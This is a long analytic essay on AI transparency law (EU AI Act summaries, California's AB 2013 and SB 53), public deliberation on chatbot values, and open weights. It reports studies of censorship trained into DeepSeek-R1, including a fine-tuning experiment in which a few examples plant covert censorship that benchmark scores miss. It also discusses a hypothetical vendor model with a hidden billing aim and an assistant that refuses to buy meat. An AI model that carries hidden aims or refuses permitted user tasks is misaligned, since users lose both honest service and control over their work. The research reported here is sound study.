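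The Act relaxes some of its other duties for open-source developers. A company normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on its model. It can skip both if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since they require neither training code nor a description of the data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also never covers the public summary, so DeepSeek and Meta have to describe their training data even though they release their weights.

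The duty applied to new models for a year before the EU's AI Office could enforce it. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries on the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had instead offered very brief descriptions, much like their previous ones. Companies asked for more time, but IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that European legislators kept 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement begins.

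Many more summaries appeared as the deadline passed. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which searches for these documents and grades them, had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and 80 by early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. New models and longer searching account for part of the increase, but the approaching deadline probably contributed. OpenAI, Google and xAI have now published summaries. OpenAI's summary for one model existed by 26 June, according to AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), more than a month before the AI Office could impose a fine.

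The threat of a fine has done less to improve the quality of the summaries. AIAL gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, meaning whether people can act on it. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and appear to have none. They include IBM's Granite 4.2 and Writer's Palmyra X6, although those two companies came first and second in the transparency index. The list is preliminary, but it suggests that a company can answer a researcher's questionnaire in full and still miss a legal deadline.

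AIAL found that most companies named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. Editions contain different pages, so a website's owner who knew the edition could check whether it included their site. No company had named the specific websites it copied, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their copying programs, and website owners need those names to block the programs. Other companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so a reader couldn't tell whether they had.

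The AI Office was investigating compliance in early December 2026, but it may struggle to find false entries. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of scientists. Someone therefore has to suspect an error before the Commission looks for it, which is harder when a summary is vague.

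### California's law on training data

AB 2013 is broader than the European rule but has less force. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics developers must cover. These include the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and makes no general exception for small developers or open weights. It provides no template, and OpenAI has published a single description that groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users.

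xAI sued California over the law in December 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets destroys its property without compensation. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later. The duty to disclose remained in effect.

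The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. California defends it as a requirement to give consumers facts about a product, which American courts usually allow. xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which would require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win, but says repeated lawsuits could suspend and revive disclosure laws unpredictably while AI keeps advancing.

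The state's defence also only partly fits the moral argument for disclosure. The state argues that disclosure helps people decide what to buy, but many people affected by an AI system never choose it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the court, that disclosure helps people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens". This is closer to Lazar's view that those who exercise power owe an explanation to the whole political community.

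### California's law on frontier developers

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone kill more than 50 people. A large frontier developer must publish its plan for assessing and preventing these risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

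Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can penalize developers for misleading promises that outsiders could otherwise punish only with bad publicity. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, since they are often the only people who know when a company is not following its published plan.

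SB 53 does not cover who financed a model, what data it was trained on or how it treats job applicants. It also gives California no power to stop a release. In October 2026 Anthropic asked that the state be able to seek court orders blocking models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

Federal action could override both California laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none had overridden AB 2013 by late November 2026.

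### Reading OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is a typical document from a leading developer. The template has three boxes for the amount of audio: less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. OpenAI ticked the largest box for both audio and video. It described the audio as publicly available "conversational, narrated, instructional, and informational material", partly as transcripts, which it had filtered for quality and safety.

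Suppose a woman who publishes an interview podcast reads this. She learns that OpenAI trained the model on an enormous amount of public audio roughly like hers, and that it also used transcripts, so the model may have learned from her guests' words without processing their voices. She can't find out whether her podcast was included. A million hours is 114 years of continuous listening, the top box has no upper limit, and the description names no platform, programme or language. If she wants to demand payment or have her guests' stories removed, her only evidence for a court is that her podcast was public.

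She would learn a little more by comparing documents. OpenAI described its video data in the same words in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, but it ticked the middle box for the amount in the first and the largest in the second. The amount of video therefore passed a million hours between the two models, but the increase might have been a few per cent or a hundredfold. The blogger Maynard, who has put the summaries into a dataset, argues that the template lets each summary reveal little, and that their value comes from comparing them.

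*AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, by the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), anticipated this result when the template appeared, calling it "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". Aggregate information is moderately useful for public debate. Citizens debating whether companies should train on public recordings without asking need to know that the practice exists and how large it is, and they can learn both from OpenAI's two ticks. The same document hardly helps the podcaster, whose claim depends on a fact about one recording.

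### Trade secrets

xAI told the court that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing similar models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. In a later filing, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The worry is reasonable in principle. Companies spend heavily to find out which data improves a model, and a competitor that knew the answer could skip the experiments.

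California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The campaign group S.T.O.P. compares the required summary to an ingredient label, which lists what is in a sauce without revealing the recipe. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

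These replies defend the law by stressing how little it demands, which makes it harder to argue that the law matters much. The Open Markets Institute, which also supports California, calls transparency "a prerequisite for accountability, competition, and democratic oversight". If that is right, a list of broad categories can't be enough. At the November hearing, one of the judges raised the opposite concern, asking California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

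Rivals and stakeholders mostly want different facts. A rival wants to know the proportions of the data mixture, how the developer filtered it and which experiments failed. A website's owner wants to know whether their site is included. Naming the edition of Common Crawl would help the owner a lot but a rival very little, since competitors can already download the whole archive. A search service could answer the podcaster without revealing the rest of the collection, and a developer could show more sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. The objection that disclosure helps rivals is strongest against publishing complete lists of sources, especially where a company found or licensed data that its rivals don't know about.

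IBM's experience also counts against the broadest version of the objection. The company earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, including an estimated cost of $10 million, and kept selling it. But a company at the frontier may have more to lose, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides protecting trade secrets. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as a reason for companies to keep quiet about data, and note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. In July 2026 a group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and answers to the tests used to judge a model, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency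 Law* (2026). A company has an interest in hiding such things, but disclosure is supposed to expose that sort of interest. Voluntary disclosure gives companies more reason to hide them, because a company that is open about its data attracts lawsuits that its silent competitors avoid. Requiring every company to disclose removes much of that disadvantage.

### The cost of complying

When Wan and colleagues invited companies to take part in the index, one declined because its team was too busy to write a report. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three companies with the best scores also sell to businesses.

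Money rarely seems to be the obstacle for large developers, since small companies and public projects such as Pleias and Apertus got the best European grades, ahead of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The top scorers may have found the task easier because they had documented their data from the start and had less to fear from describing it. A company that lost track of its sources years ago would have to pay more to describe its data, but a hospital or bank might reasonably want to know that a supplier had lost track of its sources.

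The complaint is stronger for people who adapt other developers' models. Under AB 2013, a volunteer who substantially modifies an open-weight model and offers it to Californians counts as a developer, however small the project. The volunteer can describe the data used for the modification but may know nothing about the original training data, because the company that released the weights never disclosed it. The European rules deal with this by limiting a modifier's duties to the modification, leaving the original developer responsible for the rest.

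## From disclosure to moral deliberation

If the hospital's vendor published everything it could, including its training code and the memo about billing, the patients would still have decided nothing. Someone would have to work out what the material meant and explain it in words the patients could follow. The patients would then have to understand the explanation and hear opposing reasons, including the vendor's, and their conclusion would have to reach somebody able to change the system.

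Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. The companies kept much of their knowledge about AI to themselves throughout, so these exercises test the claim that disclosure must come before moral deliberation.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant requests, which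 left 275 statements.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and scored each statement:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Each term is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen member of the group agrees. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported a statement, it scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group supported it but only half of the smaller group did, it scored 0.5. Multiplying the figures stops a large group from outvoting a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula also does not protect people whose views are too scattered to form a group of their own.

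Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one written by the company. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. Huang and colleagues, who reported the comparison, had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

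The instructions told participants that researchers at "a leading AI lab" wanted its chatbot to reflect the public's values. The instructions didn't name Anthropic or describe the model's training data, and on the method they said only that the rules would directly instruct the chatbot. Participants could also open an FAQ. Some participants misjudged what a constitution could do, and proposed that the AI should report illegal activity or keep up with current events. The organisers deleted both proposals because no constitution could make the model do these things. If these participants had better understood how training worked, they might have asked for something achievable.

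### Rankings at OpenAI, discussion at Meta

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers by applying the company's public Model Spec, which the participants did not read. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

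The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

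This was closer to an opinion survey than to deliberation, because each person judged alone. OpenAI also concedes that participants judged each behaviour separately, for example erotica without considering children's safety. In its account, OpenAI does not mention briefing participants on its aims, data or training methods.

Meta's Community Forums came closest to moral deliberation. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about chatbots. The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey, read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. An advisory committee checked the briefing. A control group of another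 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part.

Participants learned how chatbots work and what kind of data language models use. But the proposals dealt with general questions about chatbots, such as whether they should seem human or remember past conversations. Answering these questions didn't require knowing how Meta had trained its own models, and the public weights of its Llama models didn't help.

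It is hard to tell what the forum changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote on Meta's behalf that its teams had been reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. Meta now says the forums inform product and policy decisions, and that one forum may influence several decisions over time. That may well be true, but a participant would struggle to trace any particular chatbot feature to the discussion.

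Other companies have since joined. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists these findings but does not name a product that changed because of them. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

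### Deliberating about closed systems

These exercises count against the claim that people must know a system's algorithms and data before they can reason about AI together. People don't need to see a chatbot's weights to discuss whether it should remember their conversations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. They needed to know what the law proposed and why, which they could learn without any company opening its code.

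But the companies had chosen questions that people could answer despite the secrecy. They asked how chatbots in general should behave, not whether an existing system was acceptable given what it had learned from and whose interests it served. To judge whether the hospital's system was acceptable, patients would need to know its error rates for people like them and why it recommends a scan. The exercises therefore don't refute the narrower claim that people cannot judge a particular system without relevant facts about it.

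The questions also came late in development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify several earlier points at which the public could take part. The first is the decision whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Others are the decisions about which data to collect, who labels it and what the training rewards. A public that sees only the finished chatbot can't easily object to these choices, or even learn that somebody made them.

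### Whether information changes views

Meta's forum tested participants before and after a briefing, so it offers unusually good evidence about what people learn from one. The figures below are the percentages who answered correctly.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
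| What kind of data do language models use for training? | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

After a weekend on the subject, most participants in every country still got the question about training data wrong, even though the answers were all in the briefing. They had volunteered and had videos to watch and experts to question, so a summary on a company's website would presumably teach the average reader less. Still, the gains seem to have been real learning. On questions with one right answer, they came with fewer "don't know" responses, which suggests that people were filling gaps more than correcting false beliefs.

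Opinions changed less than Meta's announcement implied. Broxmeyer wrote that views had moved by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, but people who take no part in a forum also change their minds between surveys. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. By this measure, the forum had a statistically significant effect on opinions about 7 of the 38 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about two significant results per country, so the evidence of an effect is weak in the United States and fairly strong in Spain.

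The clearest changes concerned disclosure. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation reduced support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, but increased support for letting them do so if the user knew and could see and delete the history. People attached conditions to the technology, and a survey question about whether they liked chatbots would not have shown this.

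The experiment cannot separate the effects of information and discussion, because participants had both. It also relied on people with time and interest. Of the people Meta's partners invited, 39 per cent took part, and weighting the results by age, gender and education does not correct for differences in curiosity about AI.

Research on other subjects is more encouraging. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews studies in which people who deliberated gained factual knowledge, moderated their views and felt less hostile to political opponents. People are also more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. But citizens' assemblies achieve such results with 50 to 200 members, and everyone else sees only the outcome.

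### The Democracy Levels

A well-informed group may still have no influence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over to a public process. The paper distinguishes this transfer of power from "democratising" AI in the common sense of making it open and accessible.

| Level | What the public process does |
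|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the organisation requests when it likes and interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions, for example before each new model |
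| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Collective Constitutional AI was at level 1 because Anthropic chose the question and the date and had promised nothing about the result. Anthropic used the public's principles to train a research model, and later used one of those principles in training a model that it released. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A commitment to adopt the outcome would have brought it to level 3. Ovadya and colleagues also put Meta's forums at level 1, and OpenAI's survey seems to belong there too, since OpenAI decided in an internal review what to keep.

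The scale measures power separately from quality. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at level 4 because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. To judge quality, Ovadya and colleagues ask, among other things, whether participants have critical information and whether outsiders can understand and verify the process. Anthropic did fairly well on the second point because anyone can download the anonymised votes and check how the organisers chose the principles. Outsiders cannot check the training that followed, however.

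Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a decision by people who lacked important information is risky. If they are right, people should understand the issues before they get binding power. But people may have little reason to spend a weekend studying training data to give advice that a company can ignore, and a body with real power could demand better information than any company has volunteered. It may be more practical to increase people's understanding and power together.

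### When people still disagree

Information will not make everybody agree. Two patients who know exactly how often a system misses a cancer may disagree about whether shorter waiting times justify the misses. The philosophers Schuster and Kilov argued in 2025 that current alignment methods cannot handle reasonable moral disagreement of this kind. They discuss three: collecting many people's moral judgements, training on human feedback, and giving a model a constitution. Someone who rejects a model's verdict on a controversial question needs a reason to accept it anyway, such as evidence that the verdict is probably right or a fair political procedure behind it. Schuster and Kilov hold that none of the three methods provides either.

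Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this confuses the technical problem of making a model follow a set of values with the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow. The three methods address the technical problem, and either experts or the public could supply the values. Anthropic's experiment illustrates the distinction, since the company used the same training method for its own constitution and for the public's. But the difficulty remains, because somebody still has to show that the public's procedure justifies the result.

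Steingrüber and Baum trace the case for a democratic procedure to uncertainty about which values are correct. If people knew, a developer could justify a rule by proving it right. But they don't know, and they don't even agree on whether there are correct answers, which leaves a "justificatory gap". Advocates of democratic alignment hope to fill this gap politically, by giving everyone affected a say. Without that, they argue, the people who set a model's values may be illegitimately coercing those who have to live with those values.

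The argument depends on whether people have alternatives. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer disapproves. Steingrüber and Baum say this doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. It might become coercion if that assistant were the only practical way to buy food. A user may be free to stop using an assistant, but a job applicant didn't choose the model an employer uses to screen CVs and can't replace it.

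Even where a democratic procedure is needed, it faces two objections. The first is that its rules, such as equal votes, rest on values that some people reject, so the procedure must be justified before it can justify its results. The second is that people who disagree deeply may agree only on platitudes. The public constitution includes some, such as the principles of choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and being as smart as possible. A method that selects for agreement between groups will tend to drop the statements on which they differ, although these most need deliberation. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

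Another argument for public participation is that many people are more likely to be right than a few. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is 45 per cent, that falls to less than 0.1 per cent. Good information could raise voters' chances from below half to above it. But if everybody relies on one misleading briefing from the company, their errors are no longer independent, and having more voters does little to correct them. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether a system fails elderly patients, but harder to defend for moral ones.

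Experts can also handle moral uncertainty by estimating how likely each moral view is to be correct, multiplying that by how good or bad the view considers an action, and choosing the action with the best total. Suppose they give an 80 per cent chance to the view that eating meat is harmless, in which case refusing to buy it leaves the user 1 unit worse off. They give a 20 per cent chance to the view that buying it does 10 units of harm. Buying scores 0.2 × −10 = −2, and refusing scores 0.8 × −1 = −0.8. The assistant should therefore refuse, even though the experts think that buying meat is probably fine.

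A user who disagreed with this result would want to know where the 20 per cent and the 10 came from. Persistent disagreement therefore strengthens the case for openness, whoever sets the values. If everyone agreed on the right values, people would mainly need to know that the model followed them, but when people disagree, they need to know which values it follows so that they can argue against them or choose another system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. A developer can publish a constitution without releasing weights. For this purpose, people need the text, the reasons for it, and evidence of how far the model complies.

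Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough. They suggest combining the two, with safeguards against a monopoly by one AI system or by several that share the same values.

### Who explains the technology

Technical disclosure might shift power to experts rather than the public. Few patients can read training code, and those who can may have little in common with the rest. Enríquez and colleagues note that complex information puts the greatest burden on people with less education or time, which can bias deliberation towards the views of the privileged. A company could publish a great deal and claim to have consulted the public even though it had heard only from engineers and academics.

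The usual reply is that most people rely on intermediaries. Bachmann and colleagues expect that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations and regulators with technical expertise may have to represent the public in some decisions. Few people have an opinion about a model's architecture, but many care about its bias or environmental impact, and an intermediary can explain how the architecture relates to these concerns. Journalists acted as intermediaries when they reported on Grok's prompts, and researchers do so when they grade companies' summaries of training data.

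A union could do the same at a warehouse where software sets the pace of work. A researcher hired by the union might find that the software's training rewarded speed and took no account of injuries. Members could quickly understand that finding and debate what to demand without reading the code. The union could also bargain over the finding, giving members leverage as well as an explanation. The researcher would need access to the reward formula, but members would need only the finding and some reason to trust it.

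That trust can be misplaced, as it can be with an auditor whom the vendor pays. An intermediary also decides what to look for and what to leave out. Independent organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for the 2025 industry forum. But the Collective Intelligence Project had also worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, and the project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta and Cohere, two of the forum's sponsors, among the partners that used its research. This suggests that few organisations do this work and that they know the companies well, but it is not evidence of bias.

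Rival intermediaries would reduce the danger. If a patients' group, a doctors' association and the vendor each had its own expert examine the hospital's system, patients could hear where the experts disagreed and ask why. This requires wider access than a single confidential audit, but much less than publication.

Language models may make such explanations easier to produce. Enríquez and colleagues report that models can summarise thousands of contributions, translate them and adjust the language to a reader's level. They also warn that models tend to under-represent minority views in summaries and to flatter their users. A chatbot is especially ill-suited to explaining its own maker's disclosures, because the maker trained it.

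## What open access lets people change

Once the warehouse union knows what the software rewards, its members can bargain, strike or complain to a regulator without open access to the software. If the weights are public, the union or an ally can also change a copy of the software, or offer the employer a replacement, without the maker's agreement.

### How outsiders can put pressure on a developer

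Inspection raises the chance of discovery, *d* in the earlier calculation about the hospital's vendor. People who hold the weights can test a model privately for months, and the developer can't see what they are looking for.

A developer gains less from giving a model a hidden aim if customers can find the aim and train it out while keeping everything they liked about the model. But retraining helps only the people who use a retrained copy, and most users keep the version the developer released.

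If a hospital downloads a model and runs it privately, the maker can't later alter that copy or read the patients' records. By contrast, xAI could rewrite Grok's instructions in an afternoon. The maker of a downloaded model can't repair the hospital's copy either, so the hospital has to install any fixes itself.

A developer can lose income when customers switch suppliers or other companies build rival products. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer that dislikes one host's prices or filters can move to another without redesigning its products. A start-up can also build a competing product on public weights, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

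The threat to leave works like a fine. The vendor earned 3 by serving patients and 5 by increasing billing. Suppose that hospitals discover the billing aim with probability *d*, and that a share *s* of them then leave. Choosing billing earns 5(1 − *ds*) on average, so a vendor that cares only about money will serve patients if

5(1 − *ds*) < 3, which means *ds* > 0.4.

If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, more than two thirds of the hospitals must be ready to leave. A good open-weight alternative makes leaving easier, which puts pressure on the vendor even if the vendor keeps its own system closed.

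However, the hospitals may like the billing because they collect the money, and the patients are not the vendor's customers. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1970 that easy leaving ("exit") can weaken complaining ("voice"), because the customers who care most about quality leave first. If the hospitals with good engineers all move to their own copies, the vendor hears fewer complaints and the remaining hospitals may get a worse system.

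### The answers trained into DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of outsiders changing what a model was trained to do involves DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Its developer must follow rules that took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that generative AI services in China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not harm the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment before release, and the regulator can fine it or shut it down.

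Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o refused none. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons. The gap in refusals was smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that China's regulations caused the refusals.

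In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) mapped the behaviour in more detail. They drew up 96 sensitive categories using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. To avoid counting ordinary safety refusals, they threw out every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 censored 10,030 of the remaining questions. It gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97 per cent of these and refused the others outright. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning in the censored answers, which made them easy to recognise.

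The team then wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. In 66 categories, R1 censored all 30. Its censorship was less consistent when the original 10,030 questions were translated. R1 censored more than 99 per cent of them in Chinese but only 61 per cent in Farsi. The team had looked for subjects that R1 avoids, so these figures show how thoroughly it avoids them but not how often an ordinary user would notice.

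Outsiders could have learned most of this by questioning DeepSeek's chatbot, but public weights helped them find out where the behaviour came from. A company can censor a chatbot by training the model itself or by adding a filter outside it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses R1 to show how open weights let people tell which method was used. Naseh and colleagues report that the censorship persists when people run R1 on their own machines, where no filter operated by DeepSeek applies.

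*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared the R1 on DeepSeek's website with a copy hosted by Amazon and reached a different result. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, the answers from DeepSeek's own service diverged significantly from those of other companies' models, but the answers from Amazon's copy did not. This is hard to reconcile with near-total censorship in the weights, though the two studies used different questions and measures, and DeepSeek's service may add filters of its own. Nobody could make such a comparison for a model that only its maker can run.

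### How the answers got there

None of these experiments revealed what DeepSeek had done in training. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek made R1, censored only about 13 per cent of the same questions, so much of the behaviour probably came from R1's later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also traces models' geopolitical leanings to the training that follows the first pass through the data. But *DeepSeek for healthcare* notes that DeepSeek described no such step in its technical report or any other public document, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives the company no points for explaining how it acquires its data.

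A few training examples might be enough to make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the mixture. The model then gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a customer who chose models by their test scores would not have noticed the censorship.

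### Perplexity's version

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered the censorship, and trained the model on factual answers to them. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports that the new model did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning, and that the company checked for evasive answers with more than 1,000 test questions.

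The retraining largely worked on its own terms. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions and found no censored answers of the kinds they had catalogued. Perplexity did this without DeepSeek's permission and without learning how DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid these subjects. People can therefore change a model's aims without full disclosure, so long as they have the weights and can recognise the behaviour they want to remove.

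But it is hard to know whether the job is finished without knowing how the model was originally trained. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) audited a smaller R1 1776 model with 70 billion parameters, using an automated search that can find refused topics nobody thought to list. Refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions did not return in the full-precision version, but they did in a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Perplexity's fixed set of test questions had missed them. People who can't afford the hardware for the full-precision version are the most likely to use a compressed one.

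The answers that replaced the censored ones are sometimes inaccurate. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the same questions properly, GPT-4.1 rated its answers more accurate than R1 1776's in 58 per cent of comparisons. An AI judge can also be wrong, but the result suggests that an uncensored model can still be unreliable.

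A lack of refusals does not show that a model is neutral. *It's the humans, not the data* found that the Western models Llama, Gemma and Mistral tended to disfavour China, while the Chinese models varied widely. Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over Japan and the United States, but Baichuan 2 favoured it only over Venezuela and Indonesia. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fairer test than counting refusals, giving each model both a statement and its reverse. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so the test detects only consistent leanings.

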